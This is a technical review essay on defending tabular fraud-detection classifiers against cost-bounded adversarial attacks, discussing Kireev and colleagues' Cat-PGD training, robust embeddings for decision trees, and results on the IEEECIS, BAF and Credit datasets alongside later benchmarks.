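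Always taking the best next step doesn't guarantee the cheapest attack, so Kireev and colleagues compared the graph-search attack with a slower search that always finds the cheapest one. On TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, their attack cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all the models they tested, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. These outliers matter when the attack is used to test a defence. If the search finds a $20 attack but misses one for $0.20, a test with a $10 budget will wrongly count the row as safe.

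According to the embeddings paper, the search takes 1 to 10 seconds per example, which is too slow for adversarial training. With 100,000 training rows, one epoch would take between 28 hours and nearly 12 days, and the paper's longest training runs last 400 epochs.

### Two ways to make categories continuous

A gradient attack needs a continuous set to search, so both tabular papers replace the zeros and ones of one-hot encoding with weights that can also take values in between. The papers differ in how they assign costs to these weights.

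Suppose a fraudster with a gmail.com address has $10 to spend. A yahoo.com address costs $0.12 from an online shop. An earthlink.net address costs $50, because it requires a subscription to an internet provider. The fraudster can switch to yahoo.com but not to earthlink.net.

The 2022 relaxation, from the cost paper, prices every change to a feature at the cheapest one available:

$$\bar c_i(\bar x_i,\bar x'_i)=\min_t c_i(x_i,t)\cdot\tfrac12\,\|\bar x_i-\bar x'_i\|_1$$

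Here x̄ᵢ is the one-hot vector of the original value. A complete switch changes two of its entries by 1, so half the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) is 1, and switching to earthlink.net costs $0.12, the same as switching to yahoo.com. Training then treats an earthlink.net address as something any fraudster could have, so the network loses a useful sign of an honest customer. The weights also don't have to sum to one.

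The 2023 relaxation, from the embeddings paper, keeps each price and requires the weights on a feature's values to be non-negative and sum to one. With p for the weights, the limits in the example are

$$0.12\,p_{\text{yahoo}}+50\,p_{\text{earthlink}}\le 10,\qquad p_{\text{gmail}}+p_{\text{yahoo}}+p_{\text{earthlink}}=1$$

The table applies both relaxations to four sets of weights, in the order gmail, yahoo, earthlink.

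| Weights | Real attacker | 2022 relaxation | 2023 relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | $0.12, affordable | $0.12, allowed | $0.12, allowed |
| (0, 0, 1) | $50, too expensive | $0.12, allowed | $50, excluded |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | no such address | $0.02, allowed | $10, allowed |
| (1, 0, 100) | no such address | $6, allowed | excluded |

The third row shows a remaining flaw in the 2023 version. The relaxation lets an attacker buy one fifth of an earthlink.net address for one fifth of the price, although nobody can own part of an address. It also allows half of a stolen card within a $10 budget, although a whole card costs at least $20. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, reject such mixtures in tests of fraud detectors, because a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard is not a valid record. The mixtures are less of a problem in training because the perturbation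 set still contains every real attack, but the network may lose some accuracy by learning to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

Kireev and colleagues call their relaxation the tightest convex one, meaning the smallest set that contains all the real options and every mixture of them. This is true of a feature's values when there is no budget. But with a $10 budget, the tightest set in the example would contain only mixtures of gmail.com and yahoo.com.

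### Cat-PGD

Cat-PGD is projected gradient descent with a projection suited to these limits. For each training row it works as follows:

1. Start with a change δ of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and add a multiple of it to δ.
3. For each feature, move the altered weights to the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Geometrically, such weights form a simplex.
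4. Move the result to the nearest point whose total price is within the budget. These points form a weighted ℓ1 ball, in which each weight is a price.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 20 rounds in the experiments, then return to step 2 for the next of 20 gradient steps.

The rounds are necessary because step 4 can upset the sums that step 3 has just corrected. Simply alternating the two projections would lead to a point that satisfies both limits, but not always to the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by remembering what each projection removed and adding it back before the same projection runs again:

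$$\begin{aligned} z&=\Pi_{\text{simplices}}(\delta+p), & p&\leftarrow\delta+p-z,\\ \delta&\leftarrow\Pi_{\text{cost}}(z+q), & q&\leftarrow z+q-\delta \end{aligned}$$

The corrections p and q start at zero after each gradient step.

The network receives a weighted average of embeddings, such as 0.8 times the vector for gmail.com plus 0.2 times the vector for earthlink.net. Training then updates the network's weights and embeddings to reduce the loss. Kireev and colleagues sort numerical features into ten bins and treat each bin as a category. For testing, they return to the graph-search attack, which uses only real values rather than averages.

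### Datasets and prices

Earlier studies of robust decision trees used a breast cancer dataset, although patients have no reason to falsify their scans and no easy way to do so. Kireev and colleagues instead chose three financial datasets in which cheating is profitable. IEEECIS has about 600,000 online transactions, BAF (Bank Account Fraud) has a million credit applications, and Credit has about 20 million simulated card transactions. They took prices from sources such as shops that sell email accounts and darknet markets for stolen cards.

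| Dataset | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | Device type | $0.10 |
| | Email domain | $0.12 for yahoo.com, $50 for earthlink.net, some unavailable |
| | Card type | $20 for Visa or Mastercard, $25 for Discovery or American Express |
| BAF | Device and session details | $0.10 |
| | Address | about $1 |
| | Income | $10 for a fake payslip |
| | Free email to paid, or the reverse | $10, or $0.10 |
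| | Invalid phone number to valid, or the reverse | $10, or $0.10 |
| | Number of email addresses on the device | $0.10 to raise, impossible to lower |
| Credit | City of purchase | $0.10 per kilometre of travel |
| | Card type and card brand | as for card type in IEEECIS |

The budgets in the main comparison were $10 for IEEECIS, $1 for BAF and $100 for Credit. According to Kireev and colleagues, these budgets allow most possible changes, but they exclude some important ones. On IEEECIS, an attacker with $10 can't buy a card, and on BAF, an attacker with $1 can't buy a fake payslip or a valid phone number.

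### Results on TabNet

Kireev and colleagues balanced the datasets so that random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker tries to change the model's answer in one direction only, for instance from fraud to non-fraud.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: robust | Cat-PGD: clean | Cat-PGD: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 79.0% | 40.1% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| BAF | 75.5% | 48.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
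| Credit | 83.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

The undefended network's accuracy on IEEECIS falls by 38.9 points. Half of the rows are frauds, so if the network recognises frauds and honest transactions about equally well, $10 is enough to get through nearly every fraud it would otherwise catch.

Cat-PGD recovers most of this loss on IEEECIS but lowers clean accuracy by about four points. On Credit, it lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.0, which is worthwhile only if attacks are very common. If a share q of frauds comes from attackers with the stated budget, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times the clean figure plus q times the robust figure. Cat-PGD is then better than ordinary training when q is above about 11% on IEEECIS, 17% on BAF and 84% on Credit. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which a bank would not. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge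 that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy would cost more than the attacks.

After adversarial training with Cat-PGD, clean and robust accuracy are almost equal. The network probably barely uses the features an attacker can afford to change, so deleting those features might work nearly as well. The same comparison comes up again with decision trees.

Cat-PGD also beat training with the 2022 relaxation in both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the more accurate prices. On IEEECIS, accuracy falls steeply as the attacker's budget rises towards $1, because cheap email domains become affordable. It then levels off, and falls again when the attacker can buy the expensive ones.

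Training was unstable at large budgets. With a budget of $100 on IEEECIS, robust accuracy on the test data rose from 51.5% after one epoch to 61.2% after 15, then fell to 52.1% after 30, close to guessing. Kireev and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, but Cat-PGD takes 20 gradient steps, and the decline was more gradual than the sudden collapse to zero that one-step training can cause on images. They saw the same problem on Credit and responded by training for fewer epochs. If they used these test results to choose when to stop, the reported robustness at large budgets is slightly too high.

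### Invalid rows and stronger attacks

Features in a table often depend on one another. In a loan record, for example, the monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, tested more than 200 neural networks on five datasets with such relations and found that ignoring them overstates robustness. This is probably because they count an attack as failed if it produces an impossible record, so an attack that ignores the relations mostly fails and the network looks more robust than it is.

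Zeng and colleagues measured this effect on loan data. When they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the impossible records, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack recalculated the monthly payment at every step and changed only features a borrower controls, an average of 2,832.3 succeeded.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found something similar with a tree-based detector of network intrusions. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the detector's answers, but mostly through impossible records. After they discounted records that were invalid or too far from the original, the attack changed only 0.12%. An attack designed for tables changed 89.2% with realistic records, so the detector isn't safe.

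The graph-search attack only switches features to values that exist, so it can't produce a fraction of a category. It may still combine values that don't occur together, because Kireev and colleagues treat the editable features as independent. Counting such rows as successful attacks would make a classifier look less robust than it is. Adding up the prices of changes can make it look more robust. In the Credit dataset, one stolen card could change both card type and card brand, but the sum includes the price of two cards.

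The graph search may also miss attacks. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared it with a gradient attack and a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered rows. Together, these two succeeded on all but five of the rows where the graph search succeeded, and on many others. Running the two in sequence was up to 418 times faster than the graph search. Against one network for detecting phishing addresses, the graph search left accuracy at 93.2%, while the combined attack reduced it to 8.9%. These tests used an ℓ2 limit and relations between features, neither of which the graph search was designed for, so they don't show that it misses cheap attacks on IEEECIS. However, Cat-PGD's robust accuracy was measured only with the graph search, and a stronger attack with the same budget could lower it.

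### Does imperceptibility still matter?

In the same paper, Simonetto and colleagues argue that imperceptibility remains important where staff check records by hand, citing earlier research with a major bank. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) makes imperceptibility a key criterion. It measures how far an altered row is from the original, how many features have changed, how unusual the row is for the dataset, and how much the attack changes features that normally vary little. It mentions the cost approach only in its review of earlier work. Its eleven datasets include wine quality and breast cancer, where there is no obvious reason for anyone to pay for an attack.

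Kireev and colleagues reply to this objection that an attacker, such as a fraudster, can estimate the chance of being caught and subtract the expected loss from the gain. This would bring human checks into the utility-bounded model, but their experiments don't include this expected loss. On IEEECIS, for example, the gain is the amount of the transaction.

Later benchmarks have not adopted prices either. Zeng and colleagues, who also use IEEECIS, allow each encoded value to change by at most 0.1 and leave budgets in money to future work. If the encoding uses zeros and ones, an attack under that limit can't switch a card, because converting the changed values back to a valid category always returns the original one.

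### When the prices are wrong

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, agree that cost and imperceptibility are different, but object that someone has to set the prices by hand for every new dataset. Their attack instead limits the number of changed features and the size of each change, and it learns relations between features from the data. This makes it easier to apply to a new table, but it doesn't account for price differences, such as one email address costing $0.12 and another $50.

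In the cost paper, Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender doesn't need exact prices, only a lower bound on them. A classifier that resists attackers at the estimated prices will also resist attackers who have to pay more. This is right, but low estimates enlarge the perturbation set and can reduce accuracy. The 2022 relaxation is an extreme case because it gives every change the price of the cheapest one, and it did worse than the version with individual prices.

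Underestimating the attacker is more dangerous. In the cost paper's experiments, attackers with $1,000 made high profits against networks trained to resist attackers with $10. The prices are also uncertain. The cost paper priced any change of email domain on IEEECIS at $0.20, while the embeddings paper priced a switch to earthlink.net at $50. Kireev and colleagues say the cost paper's main limitation is that prices, budgets and gains must be estimated correctly, and they did not test the effect of a wrong cost model in the embeddings paper.

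## Passing robustness from a neural network to decision trees

Cat-PGD needs gradients, so it cannot train a decision tree. In the embeddings paper, Kireev and colleagues instead train a neural network against the attacker, keep only the vectors that its first layer assigns to feature values, and train ordinary trees on those vectors. Training the trees involves no attack, so any extra robustness has to come from the vectors.

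### Robust trees and shared budgets

Researchers already had ways to train robust trees directly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) attacked a boosted ensemble as it grew and trained it on the resulting examples. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) chooses each question in a tree by how well it separates the classes under the worst-case attack. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) calculates the worst-case loss exactly for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single question, and gives an upper bound on it for larger trees.

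The last two methods assume an ℓ∞ limit, which lets each feature move by up to ε independently of the others. The worst attack on a set of stumps can therefore be found by combining the worst change to each feature. If the limit instead applies to the total change across features, changing one feature leaves less room to change the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, proved that checking stumps against an attacker with this kind of limit is NP-complete, by showing that the problem includes the knapsack problem. Each feature is an item, its weight is how much of the limit is used by pushing the feature past a threshold, and its value is the damage to the classifier's score.

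Wang and colleagues therefore trained their trees with a fast approximation that never underestimates the attacker. On a small breast cancer dataset, this method reduced the share of test cases that were misclassified or open to an ℓ1 attack from 95.6% to 35.8%. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) had already included the attacker's costs in tree training, but it set a separate limit for each feature and no limit on the total.

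### Why the first layer

Programmers who reuse a network's internal vectors usually take them from the last layer. By that layer, the network has discarded information that was not useful for its task, and a decision tree cannot recover it. A first-layer embedding only replaces a single feature value with a vector, so a tree can still tell two values apart unless their vectors are identical.

The choice of layer matters on IEEECIS, where trees are more accurate than the network. A random forest had a clean accuracy of 83.6% on the original features, 83.0% on first-layer vectors and 78.8% on last-layer vectors. For LightGBM, the figures were 81.2%, 81.0% and 78.9%. With last-layer vectors, both models lost their advantage over an ordinary TabNet, which had a clean accuracy of 79.0%.

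### Training the embeddings

The obvious source of robust vectors is the first layer of a network trained with Cat-PGD, but Kireev and colleagues found that these vectors worked poorly in trees. They replaced ordinary adversarial training with a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. With Q for the embeddings, θ for the weights of the later layers, x̄ for a clean row in one-hot form and x̃′ for an attacked one, it is

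$$\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\tilde x'}\ \ell\big(f(Q\tilde x',\theta^*(Q)),y\big),\qquad \theta^*(Q)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(Q\bar x,\theta),y\big)$$

The later layers are the best ones for clean data, given the embeddings. The embeddings must keep the loss low under attack, given those layers. Training approximates this by alternating:

1. Hold the embeddings fixed and update the later layers for several steps on clean rows.
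2. Hold the later layers fixed, attack the rows with Cat-PGD, and update the embeddings to reduce the loss on the attacked rows. Repeat this for several steps, with new attacks each time.
3. Return to step 1. At the end, keep the embeddings and discard the rest of the network.

Kireev and colleagues say only that they want robustness in the first layer and can ignore it elsewhere. This probably helps because, in ordinary adversarial training, the later layers can learn to ignore the difference between gmail.com and yahoo.com. The network is then robust even if the two domains' vectors are far apart, but a tree receives the vectors without those layers. In the bilevel version, the later layers are trained on clean data and use any difference that helps. The loss under attack can fall only if the vectors change, for example by moving closer together when an attacker can afford to swap their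 values.

This is a restriction of adversarial training, though the paper calls it a relaxation. It allows only later layers that are best on clean data, so the best worst-case loss it can reach is no lower than with joint training. That is acceptable here because the later layers serve only to train the embeddings.

### Merging nearby values

Moving two vectors closer together does not guarantee that a decision tree will treat them similarly. Suppose each email domain has an embedding of just one number: 0.50 for gmail.com, 0.52 for yahoo.com and 0.90 for earthlink.net. A network's output usually changes little between 0.50 and 0.52, but a tree can split at 0.51 and give opposite answers for gmail.com and yahoo.com.

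Kireev and colleagues therefore merge close neighbours before training the tree. The algorithm measures the distance between every pair of a feature's vectors, here 0.02, 0.38 and 0.40, and sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances. It then groups values whose vectors are within that threshold of each other and replaces each vector with its group's average. With a threshold of 0.05, gmail.com and yahoo.com both become 0.51, while earthlink.net stays at 0.90. A fraudster who switches from gmail.com to yahoo.com no longer changes the tree's input, and the tree can still treat an earthlink.net address as a sign of an honest customer.

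To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained boosted stumps on BAF with three kinds of embeddings and different amounts of merging, controlled by a setting τ (zero means no merging). Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Embeddings | τ = 0 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.15 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel | 74.9% / 48.3% | 74.1% / 51.9% | 71.9% / 61.4% | 71.6% / 70.9% | 68.1% / 67.7% |
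| Ordinary adversarial training | 74.3% / 48.3% | 72.4% / 51.0% | 71.8% / 55.1% | 70.8% / 53.3% | 70.8% / 53.4% |
| Random | 74.5% / 49.1% | 71.7% / 44.7% | 71.7% / 44.7% | 71.7% / 44.7% | 68.8% / 47.3% |

Without merging, the bilevel embeddings barely improve on the 46.8% robust accuracy of stumps trained on the original features. Merging random vectors lowers clean accuracy and makes the stumps slightly more vulnerable, so having fewer categories does not by itself improve robustness. At τ = 0.15, the bilevel embeddings give 17.6 points higher robust accuracy than embeddings from ordinary adversarial training, and slightly higher clean accuracy.

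The amount of merging, set by τ, needs careful tuning. Kireev and colleagues write that even a small τ significantly improves robustness, but at τ = 0.02 the robust accuracy of the bilevel version is still 48.3%, and most of the gain comes between 0.05 and 0.15. It is also unclear which setting they used elsewhere. The paper lists τ = 0.9 for all datasets, but its main result for stumps on BAF (68.1% clean, 67.7% robust) matches the column for τ = 0.2. If they used 0.2, the main results understate what the method can do on BAF.

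### Results on four kinds of trees

The main experiment used random forests, boosted stumps, LightGBM and CatBoost, a boosting library designed for categorical features. It used the same attack and budgets as the TabNet comparison. Entries again give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Model | Input | IEEECIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | original | 83.6% / 48.0% | 72.3% / 42.8% | 78.0% / 55.2% |
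| | embeddings | 81.0% / 81.0% | 65.8% / 65.8% | 73.4% / 66.7% |
| LightGBM | original | 81.2% / 53.9% | 74.1% / 49.2% | 83.1% / 69.9% |
| | embeddings | 79.3% / 78.5% | 68.1% / 67.5% | 79.6% / 72.5% |
| Boosted stumps | original | 66.9% / 44.7% | 74.1% / 46.8% | 82.1% / 70.9% |
| | embeddings | 66.3% / 66.3% | 68.1% / 67.7% | 80.6% / 71.4% |
| CatBoost | original | 76.5% / 51.1% | 74.4% / 48.2% | 83.3% / 71.7% |
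| | embeddings | 76.1% / 72.0% | 67.2% / 67.2% | 79.7% / 71.9% |

The method works best on IEEECIS. LightGBM loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy but gains 24.6 points under attack, and it beats TabNet trained with Cat-PGD (74.9% and 72.6%) on both measures. On BAF, the TabNet trained with Cat-PGD (70.9% and 70.4%) beats all four tree models.

On Credit, the gains are small for all models except the random forest. LightGBM loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.6 points of robustness, while CatBoost loses 3.6 points and gains 0.2. The boosted models were less vulnerable to begin with, so they had less room to improve. By the same break-even calculation as for Cat-PGD, the embeddings improve LightGBM's overall accuracy if attackers with the stated budget commit more than about 7% of frauds on IEEECIS, 25% on BAF and 57% on Credit. For CatBoost on Credit, the threshold is about 95%.

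### Comparison with earlier robust trees

Kireev and colleagues used boosted stumps to compare their method with that of Wang and colleagues, because training larger boosted trees with the older method would have taken too much computation. On IEEECIS, the older method reached a clean accuracy of 52.4% and a robust accuracy of 11.1%. It did better on BAF (64.8% and 33.5%) and Credit (61.7% and 61.3%), but Kireev and colleagues' embeddings gave higher clean and robust accuracy on every dataset.

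Training the embeddings and then the stumps was also faster than the older method. On IEEECIS it took about 9.6 minutes, compared with 233 for the older method, and on Credit it took 3.3 minutes, compared with 175. The times were closer on BAF, which has fewer input dimensions, at 3.2 and 5.0 minutes.

Kireev and colleagues conclude that training against an ℓ1 distance alone is not sufficient for tabular data. The IEEECIS result is weak evidence for this, because an accuracy of 52.4% on a balanced dataset is close to guessing. The stumps had learned very little, and the distance may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues designed their method for numerical features and tested it on small medical datasets and simple images. Unlike the embeddings, their method comes with a way to prove that no attack within the limit succeeds.

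The random forest from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* was a stronger competitor. Its clean and robust accuracy were both 69.0% on IEEECIS and 61.3% on BAF. The comparison has no result for it on Credit. The forest with embeddings was 12 points better on IEEECIS and 4.5 points better on BAF.

### What "universal" covers

The embeddings are universal in that one set of vectors works with several kinds of classifier, but each set is specific to one dataset because its vectors represent the values in that table. Training also assumes one set of prices and one budget, and the experiments with trees use a single budget for each dataset.

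The method also works with FT-Transformer, a more recent network for tables than TabNet. When Kireev and colleagues repeated the BAF experiment with FT-Transformer embeddings, all four tree models improved. LightGBM rose to 71.4% on both clean and attacked data, slightly above TabNet trained with Cat-PGD, and the random forest rose to 67.5% on clean data and 67.1% on attacked data. The choice of network therefore matters, at least on BAF.

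They also put the embeddings into a TabNet that had already been trained on clean data. On IEEECIS, this raised robust accuracy from 40.1% to 61.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 69.0%, and Cat-PGD was clearly better. They recommend the shortcut only when adversarial training is unavailable, for instance because computing power is limited. On Credit, though, the shortcut may be the better choice, with 82.1% clean and 71.5% robust accuracy, compared with 72.8% and 72.6% for Cat-PGD.

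Kireev and colleagues leave very small and very large datasets to future work. The network may overfit on the small ones, and adversarial training takes more computation on the large ones.

### Would deleting the features work as well?

In several of these results, clean and robust accuracy are equal. The random forest on IEEECIS, for example, scores 81.0% on both, so the attack fooled it on almost none of the rows it had classified correctly. The simplest explanation is that merging gave the same vector to all the values an attacker could usefully swap. The tree would then receive the same input before and after the change, so its robustness would not depend on the strength of the attack used for testing. Kireev and colleagues don't report which values merged, so this is an inference.

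A defender can get the same immunity without a neural network by removing every feature that an attacker can edit. Kireev and colleagues used this as a baseline in the cost paper, masking the editable features with zeros in both training and testing. They argued that a practical defence must be more accurate than this baseline, because otherwise masking gives a better tradeoff. Masking lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEECIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on HomeCredit. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on a dataset of Twitter bots, so they saw no room for a better defence and left that dataset out of the defence experiments.

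The embeddings paper has no masking baseline. In both papers, the attacker can edit the same three features on IEEECIS, but the forest's 81.0% isn't directly comparable with the 68.5% from the cost paper because the models and data preparation differ. If masking lowered the forest's accuracy by the same seven points, it would be 76.6%, still below 81.0%. The embeddings therefore probably preserve useful information from the editable features. Those features certainly contain some, since an attacker with $10 can't buy a new card or an earthlink.net address.

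The case for the embeddings is weaker elsewhere. Stumps on IEEECIS lose only 0.6 points with the embeddings, but they might lose as little with masking. On BAF, the tree models lose 6.0 to 7.2 points of clean accuracy with the embeddings, and there is no masked result for comparison.

Another useful control would be to merge values using only the cost matrix, grouping those that an attacker can swap within the budget. The test with random vectors rules out arbitrary merging as the explanation, but it doesn't show that choosing the groups requires a neural network.

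### Later work on robust trees

Recent studies have continued to train trees directly. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a simple method for random forests and XGBoost. It alters training rows using Square Attack, a random search guided by the classifier's scores. It then adds altered rows equal to 25% of the original data and retrains the model. On a phishing dataset, this raised XGBoost's robustness score against the same attack from 0.372 to 0.755, close to the random forest's 0.769.

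*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares eight ways of training tree ensembles, six of them meant to improve robustness, but does not include the embeddings. On a sample of IEEECIS, one of its six datasets, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.00015 reduced an ordinary random forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. GROOT, which chooses a tree's questions by their worst-case result, was 76% accurate under the same attack and trained in 2.5 seconds. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method was 78% accurate but took 47 minutes to train.

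These figures are weak evidence about attackers with money to spend, because Gerlach and colleagues turned categories into numbers along a line, and a change of 0.00015 is far too small to switch one card type for another. They cite the cost paper among works on distances better suited to tabular data, but leave such distances to future research. They also warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the more common class, and suspect that some of their boosted trees did so on the fraud data. Kireev and colleagues' balanced datasets avoid this problem.

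Gerlach and colleagues measured robustness with an exact solver, which determines whether any successful attack exists within the limit. The solver took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. A budget in dollars would add only one linear constraint to the solver's program, so the method should also work for trees trained on robust embeddings, at least for small ensembles. It would give exact figures instead of the upper bounds from the graph-search attack.
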